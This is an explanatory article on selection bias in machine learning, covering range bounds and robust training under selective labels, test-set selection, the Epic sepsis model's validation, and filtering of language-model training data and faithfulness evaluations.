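An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still calculate a range for the share of patients who have the disease. Among the clinic's patients with the symptom, 40% had a test and 65% of those had the disease, so known cases make up 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26 of the group. The other 60% had no test, and anywhere from none to all of them could have the disease, so the true share lies between 0.26 and 0.26 + 0.6 = 0.86. For patients without the symptom, it lies between 0.056 and 0.656.

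The width of each range equals the share of patients who weren't tested, 0.6, so the ranges would be just as wide for a clinic with a million patients and the same testing rates. Only testing a larger share of patients or adding an assumption can narrow them.

Randomly assigning patients to doctors narrows the range, even without the condition that the two-doctor formula needed. Both doctors' patients with the symptom have the same true disease rate, apart from chance, so that rate must lie within both doctors' ranges.

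| Testing rates (suspected, others) | Lenient doctor's range | Strict doctor's range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40%; 40% and 0% | 0.36–0.76 | 0.16–0.96 | 0.36–0.76 |
| 90% and 30%; 30% and 10% | 0.39–0.79 | 0.13–0.93 | 0.39–0.79 |

Both combined ranges include the true 0.5, even for the second pair of doctors, where the formula gave 0.65. In this example, the lenient doctor's data alone determine each combined range, because fewer of that doctor's patients are untested.

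#### Training on a range

Chen and colleagues train a classifier to have the smallest possible worst-case error. For patients with the symptom, the true share lies between 0.36 and 0.76. If it is 0.76, answering "no" produces 52 percentage points more errors than answering "yes". If it is 0.36, answering "yes" produces 28 points more errors than answering "no". The robust answer is therefore "yes", and this group gets that label in training with a weight of 0.52 − 0.28 = 0.24. For patients without the symptom, the range is 0.076 to 0.476, which is entirely below one half, so they get the label "no" with a weight of 0.848. Any classifier that accepts weights can learn from these labels.

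They tested this on 10,459 home loan applications with known outcomes. Ten simulated loan officers decided which outcomes to reveal, partly using information that the classifiers did not have. Weighting by recorded inputs did about as well as no correction. The methods that used the officers' identities did better, and their advantage grew as the hidden information influenced the officers' decisions more.

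The classifier trained on ranges did best, even in simulations where the exact formula was valid. Chen and colleagues suggest that the formula is hard to use because it divides one estimated quantity by another. When the officers differ little, the denominator is small and any error in it has a large effect. But the study simulated the decisions and assigned the officers at random, so a real bank might gain less.

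#### Limits on the unselected cases

An expert can often make at least a rough comparison between people with and without labels. Rambachan and colleagues turn such comparisons into ranges. Suppose the clinic's doctors are confident that an untested patient is at most as likely to be ill as a tested patient with the same symptom, and at least half as likely. For patients with the symptom, the untested rate then lies between 0.325 and 0.65. The share of all patients with the symptom who are ill lies between 0.26 + 0.6 × 0.325 = 0.455 and 0.65, much narrower than the range of 0.26 to 0.86 without the doctors' comparison. For patients without the symptom, the range is 0.098 to 0.14.

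The same framework can use other sources of information. For example, a bank that rejected a mortgage application may know whether the applicant defaulted on a credit card. This helps if card and mortgage defaults match as often among rejected applicants as among accepted ones. Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on outcomes to limits on how hidden factors affected past decisions, because it can be hard to reason about what influenced a judge or doctor.

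Rambachan and colleagues applied the approach to 372,346 loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Whether an application was funded depended partly on the applicant, since some turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because they had a better one elsewhere. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were between one and two times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same recorded characteristics, and used the highest default risk consistent with that assumption as a new credit score.

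That score is the ordinary score multiplied by (1 + the probability of not being funded), so it raises the estimated risk most for the kinds of applicant the bank had rarely funded. If the bank lent to the safest third under each score, the decisions would differ for 10.1% of all applications. An untestable assumption can therefore matter this much to applicants, and nobody can tell which score is more accurate because nobody knows how the unfunded applicants would have behaved.

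The same choice arises in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which examines whether algorithms could improve on human decisions. Its exact answers require labels to be missing at random given the recorded inputs. If the decision-maker saw information that is not in the data, the paper obtains only ranges.

### Limiting the strength of hidden selection

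Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, limit the selection mechanism instead. Recorded inputs may affect selection as strongly as they like, but the outcome may change the selection probability only by a limited factor once the inputs are known. For some Γ of at least 1, they assume that

1/Γ ≤ P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x) ≤ Γ.

If Γ = 1, selection depends only on the inputs. They call the general case conditional Γ-biased sampling.

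In the hidden-cause example, the doctors test 52% of diseased patients with the symptom and 28% of healthy ones, compared with 40% overall. The ratios are 1.3 and 0.7, so the smallest Γ that covers both is 1/0.7 = 10/7, or about 1.43. The same Γ also covers the patients without the symptom.

The formula for P(y | x, S = 1) turns this limit into a range. It implies that the true probability of each outcome lies between 1/Γ and Γ times its share in the selected sample. With Γ = 10/7, this means:

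- The disease rate lies between 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 and 0.65/0.7 = 0.93.
- The healthy share lies between 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 and 0.35/0.7 = 0.50.

The two shares must add up to 1, so the healthy share limits the disease rate to between 0.50 and 0.755, which is the tighter restriction at both ends. The true rate, 0.50, is at the edge of the range because Γ is as small as it can be.

#### Training against the worst case

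Sahoo and colleagues look for the model with the lowest risk under the least favourable population that Γ allows. For any given model, that population contains more of the examples that the model predicts badly. At each input, the fraction 1/(Γ + 1) of examples with the largest losses count Γ times as much, and the rest count 1/Γ times as much. With Γ = 2, the third with the largest losses counts double and the other two thirds count half, so the weights still average 1.

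The worst examples change whenever the model changes. To avoid recalculating them separately, Sahoo and colleagues introduce a threshold α(x) and minimise the average of

ℓ/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)α(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(ℓ − α(x), 0),

where ℓ is the ordinary loss. An increase in ℓ counts 1/Γ times below the threshold and Γ times above it. The middle term keeps α(x) from rising too far, and minimising the whole expression puts the threshold in the right place. Two neural networks learn together, one for the prediction and one for α(x). They call the method RU regression, after the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev.

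For the clinic's yes-or-no outcome and squared loss, the best robust output is the value in the range closest to one half. The table shows the result for several values of Γ.

| Γ | Range with symptom | Range without symptom | Robust outputs | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.65 and 0.14 | 0.164 |
| 1.2 | 0.58–0.71 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.58 and 0.17 | 0.159 |
| 10/7 | 0.50–0.755 | 0.10–0.20 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.160 |
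| 2 | 0.33–0.83 | 0.07–0.28 | 0.50 and 0.28 | 0.173 |

A moderate Γ improves on ordinary training but doesn't reach the best possible risk, 0.154. With Γ = 2, the model is worse than one with no correction. Robust training moves the output for patients with the symptom towards the truth, but it moves the output for patients without the symptom from 0.14 to 0.20 or more, further from the true share of 0.10. This is because it guards against doctors having missed ill patients, when in fact they tested a disproportionate number of them. The clinic would do better with the earlier one-sided limit, which assumes that untested patients are between half as likely and equally likely to be ill as tested ones. The robust outputs would then be 0.50 with the symptom and 0.14 without it, for a risk of 0.155.

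The limit also has to apply at each input separately. Sahoo and colleagues compare their method, which does this, with a version that limits selection by inputs and outcome together. In their example, the outcomes are 4 or −4 in one group and 10 or −10 in another. Two thirds of the outcomes in each group are positive, and three quarters of the examples belong to the second group. Ordinary training predicts 1.33 for the first group and 3.33 for the second. With Γ = 1.25, their method halves both predictions, since the same hidden selection could have affected either group. The joint version lowers the second prediction to 2.19 and leaves the first unchanged, because it concentrates on the group with the larger errors.

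If the model has to be simple, such as a straight line, the method also needs importance weights for the recorded inputs. Like importance weighting, the method loses its effect if a large network fits every training example, so Sahoo and colleagues use early stopping.

#### Intensive care and health surveys

Sahoo and colleagues first predicted how many days patients would spend in intensive care, using 20 measurements and personal characteristics from the first 24 hours. They used data on 19,571 patients from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. They resampled the training data in two ways, one over-representing common lengths of stay and the other over-representing rare ones. As Γ increased, the error fell on the original patient population and rose on the biased one. The version of the method with a joint limit improved much less. Because the selection was artificial and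 depended directly on the outcome, the experiment tests the method on the problem it was designed for.

Their other study used two real surveys from 2021. They trained the models on the Household Pulse Survey, a US online survey with about 1.1 million responses but a response rate of 2–10%. They tested them on 423,807 responses to the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. The models predicted a score for anxiety and depression from 44 personal and state-level characteristics. Earlier research had found that the online survey gave implausibly high rates of both conditions, perhaps because people who chose to respond differed psychologically from those who did not.

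Increasing Γ again lowered the loss on the telephone survey and raised it on the online one. When Γ became too large, the loss on the telephone survey rose too, as in the clinic. Adding importance weights improved the linear model slightly and made little difference to the neural network, which fits the earlier result that flexible models need them less.

The telephone survey only approximates the truth. More than half of the people contacted did not respond, and people may describe their mental health differently to an interviewer than on a website. The 2021 telephone survey also did not ask the questions used to calculate the score, so Sahoo and colleagues estimated the score from another question, using a formula based on the 2018 survey. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect differences in measurement. Still, the method was tested on real selection that nobody had designed to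 suit it.

#### Choosing Γ

A developer cannot determine the right Γ from the selected data, because the outcomes needed to do so are missing. Sahoo and colleagues could see where the loss stopped falling only because they had outcomes from the telephone survey. Without such data, a developer has to judge how much the outcome could have affected selection beyond the recorded inputs, and can report how the predictions change over a plausible range of Γ.

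A small random sample may be more useful than a long debate about Γ. If the clinic tested 100 randomly chosen patients with the symptom, it could estimate their disease rate to within about ten percentage points, without assuming anything about the doctors' suspicions. That interval would be about 20 points wide, compared with 25.5 points for the range with Γ = 10/7 and 60 points for the range without assumptions.

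## Checking a model when the test data were selected too

A random sample of outcomes can also show how well a finished model works, which the usual test cannot do after biased selection. Developers normally set aside a random part of their labelled data, train on the rest and measure the error on the held-out part. This is good at catching a model that has memorised its training examples, but the held-out part has the same distribution as the rest of the selected sample, P(x, y | S = 1), so the held-out error is an estimate of the selected-sample risk.

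In the clinic that tests 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy, the trained model's squared error is therefore about 0.183 on held-out patients but 0.216 among all patients. The model also scores better than the correct one on the held-out test. A larger test set makes the error estimate more precise but does not remove its bias.

### Ranking models by cross-validation

Cross-validation splits the data repeatedly so that every example serves once as test data, but those test examples went through the same selection as the training examples. Fan and Davidson, in *ReverseTesting* (2006), measured how often it picks the better of two models after input-dependent selection. They sorted the training data of five public datasets by the first input and deleted the first quarter, but left the test sets whole. Four kinds of classifier on each dataset gave 30 pairs to compare. Ten-fold cross-validation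 picked the better classifier in 17 of the 30 pairs, and guessing would get about 15 right. Its accuracy estimates were wrong by 6.2 percentage points on average and by 20.9 in the worst case.

Chance probably explains some of these failures. All the accuracies on the wine test set are multiples of 1/18, so that set may have contained as few as 18 records. Fan and Davidson also used much larger datasets on charity donations and credit card fraud, where cross-validation ranked 7 of 12 pairs correctly. However, the fraud model learned from earlier months than those in the test set, so change over time may have contributed to the failures.

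Their alternative uses the unlabelled test inputs. Each of the two models labels these inputs, and the developer trains new classifiers on each set of labels and scores them on the original training data. The developer then ranks higher the model whose labels produced better classifiers. This method ranked 25 of the 30 pairs and all 12 of the others correctly. But the scores still rely on labels from the selected training data, so if selection has changed P(y | x), the method favours models that reproduce the distorted relation.

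A selected test set can also make a whole family of methods look better than it is. *Sample Selection Bias in Evaluation of Prediction Performance of Causal Models* (2021) re-examined several causal models that had seemed good at predicting the effects of switching off genes. On a less biased test set, they did no better than standard methods such as Lasso, a form of regression that uses only associations.

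### Comparing selected and unselected inputs

The easiest check needs no new labels. A developer trains a classifier to distinguish selected examples from unselected ones by their inputs, then tests it on held-out examples. A common score is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the classifier scores a random selected example higher than a random unselected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two groups. For a single variable, a two-sample test such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can replace the classifier.

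The table applies this check to three of the clinic's testing rules. The other columns give the squared error of the model each rule produces. The weighted error is the held-out error after importance weights restore the pool's mix of symptoms.

| Testing rule | AUC, tested against untested | Held-out error | Weighted error | Error among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of those with the symptom, 10% of the rest | 0.75 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
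| 80% of the diseased, 20% of the healthy | 0.63 | 0.183 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| 60% of those under unwritten suspicion, 20% of the rest | 0.50 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.164 |

The first rule produces the largest difference in inputs but does not harm this model. The third rule distorts the model's outputs without producing any difference in inputs. Comparing inputs detects selection on the outcome only if that selection also changes the mix of inputs, as the second rule does. Even then, the developer cannot tell the cause, because selection by symptom could give the same AUC. A developer who finds a difference therefore has reason to find out how the selection worked, but finding none is only weak evidence that the sample is sound.

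The held-out error under the third rule is almost right only because two mistakes happen to nearly cancel. It is too low for patients with the symptom (0.228 instead of 0.273) and too high for the others (0.120 instead of 0.092).

### Weighting the test score

The weights that correct training can also correct a test score if the assumption about selection behind them is right. Under the first rule, the weighted error equals the true error. Under the second, weighting restores the share of patients with the symptom but not the disease rate within each group, so it closes only about a quarter of the gap. The wrong model also still scores better than the correct one, with a weighted error of 0.192 against 0.254. If the clinic knew from a survey that 26% of patients have the disease, it could weight the diseased and the healthy to match, and the weighted error would be the true 0.216.

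Some measures change under selection even when the model is correct. Developers often report a model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. The correct model has an AUC of 0.75 among all the clinic's patients. Its AUC is 0.65 among those tested under the first rule, because most of them have the symptom and the model has less to distinguish them by. Under the second rule, which selects on the outcome alone, the AUC is 0.75 both among all patients and among those tested, so it would not show that this rule has made every probability too high.

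### A random audit sample

The most reliable check is to draw examples at random from the target population, label all of them and keep them out of training. Suppose the clinic with the 80/20 rule draws 400 of its 10,000 patients. About 142 will already have a test result, so the clinic needs about 258 new tests and has to remove the 142 from the training set.

The number of labels to collect depends on how much the loss varies between patients. For the model with outputs of 0.8 and 0.308, the squared error is 0.04 for 20% of patients, 0.64 for another 20%, 0.48 for 6% and 0.09 for the remaining 54%. The standard deviation, σ, is 0.233. A 95% confidence interval for the average extends 1.96σ/√n on either side, which is 0.023 for n = 400. To reach a chosen margin m, the clinic needs

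n = (1.96σ/m)².

If an audit's average equals the true value, 0.216, its interval runs from 0.193 to 0.239 and excludes the held-out figure of 0.183. But the average varies by chance from audit to audit, so the interval would exclude 0.183 in only about four audits out of five. Raising this to 19 out of 20 takes about 660 labels. With 100 labels, the margin of error is 0.046, which is larger than the 0.033 gap between the true value and the held-out figure.

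Comparing the average prediction with the disease rate is a more sensitive use of the labels than comparing average losses. The model's average prediction across all patients is 50%, but only 26% have the disease. An audit of 50 patients would show that the predictions are about 24 percentage points too high on average, give or take 11. Comparing two models on the same patients also helps, because some of the chance variation cancels. With 400 labels, the correct model's advantage in average loss is 0.062, give or take 0.021.

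### An upper bound without labels from the target

Sometimes a developer cannot get outcomes from the target population at all. Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on a model's population risk for this situation. They divide the causes of selection into two sets. Call the first A, for which the developer has individual records from both the selected sample and the target population, such as income in a census. Call the second B, which the developer has only for the selected examples. The bound is

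population risk ≤ E[w(A) × φ × ℓ | S = 1],

where w(A) = P(A) / P(A | S = 1) is an ordinary importance weight and

φ = max over b of P(x, y | A, b, S = 1) / P(x, y | A, S = 1).

The proof has three steps:

1. The population risk is a weighted average of the losses in the selected sample. The exact weight is w(A) times P(x, y | A) / P(x, y | A, S = 1), and the developer does not know P(x, y | A).
2. P(x, y | A) is an average of P(x, y | A, b) over the values of B, in unknown proportions. If A and B together account for selection, each P(x, y | A, b) is the same in the selected sample, where the developer can estimate it.
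3. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so replacing it with the maximum can only raise the result.

The second step requires S to be independent of the inputs and outcome given A and B. The argument also needs positivity and a loss that is never negative.

If the clinic that tests 90% of patients with a family history and 10% of the others has recorded the history only for tested patients, A is the symptom and B is the history. The trained model outputs 0.70 for patients with the symptom and 0.214 for those without it. Among patients with the symptom, 80% of those with a family history have the disease, as do 40% of those without one. So whatever proportion of this group has a family history, at most 80% of the group are diseased and at most 60% are healthy. The model's squared error is 0.09 for the diseased patients and 0.49 for the healthy ones, so the group's mean squared error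 is at most 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.366. The same calculation gives 0.228 for patients without the symptom, and the overall bound is 0.283.

The model's true risk is 0.178, so the bound is valid but loose. One reason is that 80% and 60% add up to more than 100%, which no real population can match. In this example, a developer could instead use the overall risk of the riskier of the two history groups, which gives a tighter bound of 0.262.

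To use the method on real data, the developer also needs the target population's mean and variance for every variable that might belong to B. Published statistics often include these. Liu and colleagues' procedure then searches for selection probabilities that make the weighted sample match the published figures. It repeats this on 1,000 resampled datasets and keeps the variables that clearly help predict selection.

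They tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that links surveys to medical records. They simulated selection by factors such as income and insurance, and chose prediction tasks on which the model did noticeably worse in the full population.

| | Bound | Weighting by the known causes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks where the figure was not below the true loss, within a small tolerance | 97% | 82% |
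| Average difference from the true loss (log loss) | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first row favours the bound by design, since a good estimate should fall below the truth about as often as above it. Weighting was closer to the truth on average. The bound suits users who would rather be too cautious than too confident, such as a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model. But with small samples or strong selection, even the bound can be too low.

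Liu and colleagues also tested the bound on real selection, using MIMIC-IV, a set of records from a single Boston hospital, as the selected data and All of Us as the target. The bound was close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, and much better than the weighting methods. They also calculated a bound for predicting deaths in hospital, where the true loss is unknown. The two tasks that could be checked are little evidence, and All of Us is itself a sample of people who chose to enrol.

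The bound does not cover selection by the outcome itself or by something nobody recorded. Under the 80/20 rule, the clinic has no variable B to take a maximum over, so the bound is just the weighted error of 0.192, which is below the true error of 0.216.

### Predicting only for some patients

Another response to a doubtful test is to restrict which patients get a prediction. In *Sample selection bias in machine learning for healthcare*, Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose training one network to predict the outcome and another to predict whether a patient would have entered the study. The model then makes predictions only for patients who resemble those selected and refers the rest to clinicians. The two networks are separate in T-Net and share their early layers in MT-Net.

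They first measured how much harm selection does. They trained networks on selected patients and compared the networks' AUC on similar patients with their AUC on all patients. The non-selected share ranged from 5% to 40%.

| Data | Average loss of performance | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Over 7% | 22% |
| COVID-19 records from Mexico | 2% | Over 6% |
| US diabetes survey | 3% | Over 10% |

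The synthetic result reflects an unusually harsh selection rule. One random rule determines the outcome from the inputs, apart from 1% noise, and a patient enters the study only if the outcome differs from what a second random rule predicts. Reversing the second rule therefore predicts every selected patient correctly and every non-selected patient wrongly. A network can learn little from the selected data about which rule actually determines the outcome, which probably explains why several correction methods performed close to chance on the non-selected patients.

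In the two real datasets, the simulated selection depended only on the inputs, so the smaller drops in performance there are a better guide to the effects of that kind of selection. Those drops may be partly due to a different mix of patients, which can change the AUC even when the model is no worse.

T-Net's AUC stayed within 0.005 of the figure for selected patients on both real datasets. This shows that it can identify those patients, but not that it predicts better than its rivals, because Chauhan and colleagues scored it only on the patients it accepted and scored most of its rivals on everyone. Patients it rejects get no benefit from it, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that these patients may belong to groups that already receive worse care. The method also assumes that the recorded inputs explain selection, so it would not help where selection depended on the doctors' unwritten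 suspicion.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, released its widely adopted sepsis model in 2018. Sahoo and colleagues say Epic reported an AUC of 0.73, but they seem to have confused the model with Epic's model for hospital readmissions. Epic's reported range for the sepsis model was 0.76–0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) and Contagion's *Evaluation of sepsis prediction tool raises questions about proprietary tools*.

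*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

Differences between hospitals are one explanation. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the AUC was lower at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. As in the clinic, a different mix of patients can lower the AUC even if the model's probabilities are right.

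Epic and its critics also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

A model's test score can also depend on when the test data were recorded. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. An order for antibiotics shows that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that uses such orders can score well without flagging infections before doctors suspect them.

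Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82–0.92 and the old one 0.65–0.84. All four systems had tuned the new version locally, so the study does not show how it performs without tuning. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

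Selection affects these test data too. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The study also counted a case only if doctors had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, which excludes untreated sepsis. To find out how many untreated cases the model misses, hospitals would have to review the records of a random sample of patients, including those no doctor suspected of having an infection.

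## Applying the steps to language-model training data

Developers of language models also train on selected samples, but they usually write the selection rule themselves. A language model first learns from web text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so X is the text so far and Y is the token that follows. Developers then train it on worked solutions to problems and on people's choices between pairs of answers. They often filter all three kinds of data, and S is 1 for the examples they keep.

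| Filter | S = 1 if | S depends on | Training minimises the loss on | Intended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | A document's score passes a threshold | The whole document, including its topic and style | High-scoring documents | Less noise, better benchmark results |
| Correctness | A checker accepts the model's solution | The solution, and so the problem's difficulty | Accepted solutions, mostly to easier problems | No wrong solutions |
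| Agreement | All annotators give the same label | The labels, and how divided people are | Examples with a clear majority | Fewer labelling mistakes |

### Web-text quality filters

One way to build a quality filter is to train a classifier to distinguish a small reference set from ordinary web text, then keep the documents that score highest. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the reference set for the DCLM-fastText filter combines synthetic instructions and answers with top-voted explanations from a Reddit forum. The FineWeb-Edu filter is instead trained to predict a language model's ratings of the educational value of web pages, from 0 to 5. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, the collection that FineWeb-Edu filters, while a threshold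 of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. Measured in tokens, P(S = 1) is therefore about 9% at a threshold of 3 and 36% at a threshold of 2.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a filter with a reference set selects. Let r(d) be the density of document d in the reference set divided by its density on the web. An ideal classifier's score is r/(1 + r), which rises with r. If the filter keeps every document with r of at least τ, the density of the kept text is

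p_web(d) / P(S = 1) if r(d) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The earlier identity for a selected sample applies here, with a selection probability of 1 or 0 for each example. The filter is designed to give some examples a probability of 0, which violates positivity, so weighting the remaining examples cannot undo the filter.

Because the filter uses this ratio, it can also drop text that is common in the reference set. Suppose recipes make up 5% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 2.5 for recipes and 10 for physics, so a strict filter would keep the physics and drop the recipes, even though recipes are five times as common in the reference set.

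The filter reads the whole document, including the tokens the model will have to predict, so this selection is not input-dependent in the sense used so far. The words "My landlord won't fix the heating, so" probably continue differently on a legal advice page than in an angry forum post, so a filter that keeps only the legal advice pages changes P(y | x) as well as the mix of topics. The change in P(y | x) should shrink as the preceding text gets longer, because a few paragraphs usually show what kind of document it is.

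A separate problem is that the score may partly measure style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and told it to preserve the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two similar classifiers gave larger increases. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of documents, a large share for filters this strict, failed the threshold of 3 in their original form and passed it after the rewrite.

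Some of the increase may be deserved, since rewriting can make a muddled page clearer. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge, however, that automatic rewriting introduces errors. They asked people to rate 100 documents by the same criteria as the language model. The human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's, but the sample consisted of documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the figure does not apply to web pages in general.

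### Which writers and topics drop out

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) linked 10.3 million websites to what their creators wrote about themselves, and ran ten quality and language filters on a page from each site. One set of simple rules, which checks features such as length and repetition, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% of pages from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages were lists of products. Lucy and colleagues also simulated removing the 10% of pages that scored lowest on a classifier like the one used for GPT-3, which would have removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Nearly all of the filters favoured individuals over organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors.

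*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and pages linked from Reddit favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

Filters can also favor one dialect over another. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared how 16 filters score web texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen gave lower average scores to African American Language. A classifier labeled 0.03% of FineWeb documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. By the same identity, a document with this label was about 3% as likely to survive as an average one.

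Part of that drop is probably intended. Native speakers checked texts that the same classifier had flagged in another collection and found features of the dialect in only 23–45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. To find out how much of the drop is intended, somebody would have to check a random sample of the discarded documents by hand.

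It is also hard to predict which way a filter will skew the data. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of real people in web text before and after filtering.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier, WebText reference | 44.6% removed | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia reference | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
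| List of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. Their figures support this for the word list, but both quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering. Calculating from the table gives a share of 24.7% after the WebText classifier and 21.2% after the word list.

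Studies of filters can themselves suffer from selection bias. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, report that the same word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. However, the comparison included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, so these are not the rates at which the list removes such sentences from the web. The study's two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the content that filters flagged, but that figure comes from a sample of 500 sentences in which the researchers deliberately over-represented cases where automated systems disagreed.

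### Solutions that pass a checker

Developers can teach a model to solve problems by having it write solutions, running a checker on the answers and training on the solutions that pass. Here X is the problem and Y is the written solution. For each problem, the kept solutions follow the model's own distribution restricted to accepted answers, which is the intended change. But filtering also changes the mix of problems, because a problem's chance of contributing a solution is its pass rate.

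Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems. Half are easy, with a pass rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.1. One attempt at each yields about 450 solutions to easy problems and 50 to hard ones, so 90% of the training data concerns the easy half. Weighting each solution by one over its problem's pass rate restores the balance. The weights are 1.11 and 10, and the effective sample size is

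1,000² / (450 × 1.11² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 180,

or 36% of the 500 solutions.

The developer can instead keep sampling until every problem has one solution. This takes about 1.1 attempts for an easy problem and 10 for a hard one, or 5,556 attempts in total, and produces 1,000 solutions that need no weights. Both methods take about 5.6 attempts per effective example, but repeated sampling covers all 500 hard problems instead of about 50 and does not spend training time on hundreds of solutions with little weight.

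To weight examples by pass rate, the developer has to estimate the rates, and one attempt per problem gives an estimate of only 0 or 1. With ten attempts, about 35% of the hard problems have no accepted solution and are missing from the training data. The estimated pass rates for the rest are too high on average, because only problems with at least one success remain. Weighting by these estimates makes each solved problem count equally, so hard problems make up 39% of the weighted total instead of 50%. Repeated sampling also misses hard problems if the developer limits the number of attempts. With a limit of 20, 12% of them remain unsolved. Neither method helps with problems that the model never solves, because positivity fails for them.

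A checker that tests only the final answer also accepts some unsound reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning always gives the right answer, and unsound reasoning gives it 5% of the time. To produce the pass rates above, the model must reason soundly on about 89% of attempts at easy problems and 5% of attempts at hard ones. Unsound reasoning then makes up 0.6% of the accepted solutions to easy problems and 47% of the accepted solutions to hard ones. In the unbalanced training set, 5% of all solutions are unsound. Restoring the balance by either method raises this to 24%.

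*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that models can tolerate low or moderate noise in step-by-step reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring for a noise level of 5%, but less so for 24%. The correction for difficulty therefore works best with a checker that also examines the reasoning steps.

The original mix is not necessarily the best one to train on. A developer may want more hard problems than the pool contains, or fewer if the model cannot yet learn from them. The developer should choose those proportions, but with one attempt per problem they depend on the model's existing abilities.

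### Scoring only the correct answers

Selection can also distort an evaluation. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if the answer depends on it. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines the effect of measuring faithfulness only on problems that the model answered correctly.

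They used arithmetic problems made of several linked operations. For each one, they recorded whether the model's answer was correct (C = 1). Then they changed an intermediate value, had a program calculate the new right answer, and recorded whether the model gave it (A = 1). The program can do this for every problem, including those the model first got wrong, so the researchers could compare the selected score with the score for all problems. The gap between them is

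Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

the earlier covariance formula with C as the sampling indicator.

| Model | Problems | Correct at first | Faithful, all | Faithful, correct only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
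| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

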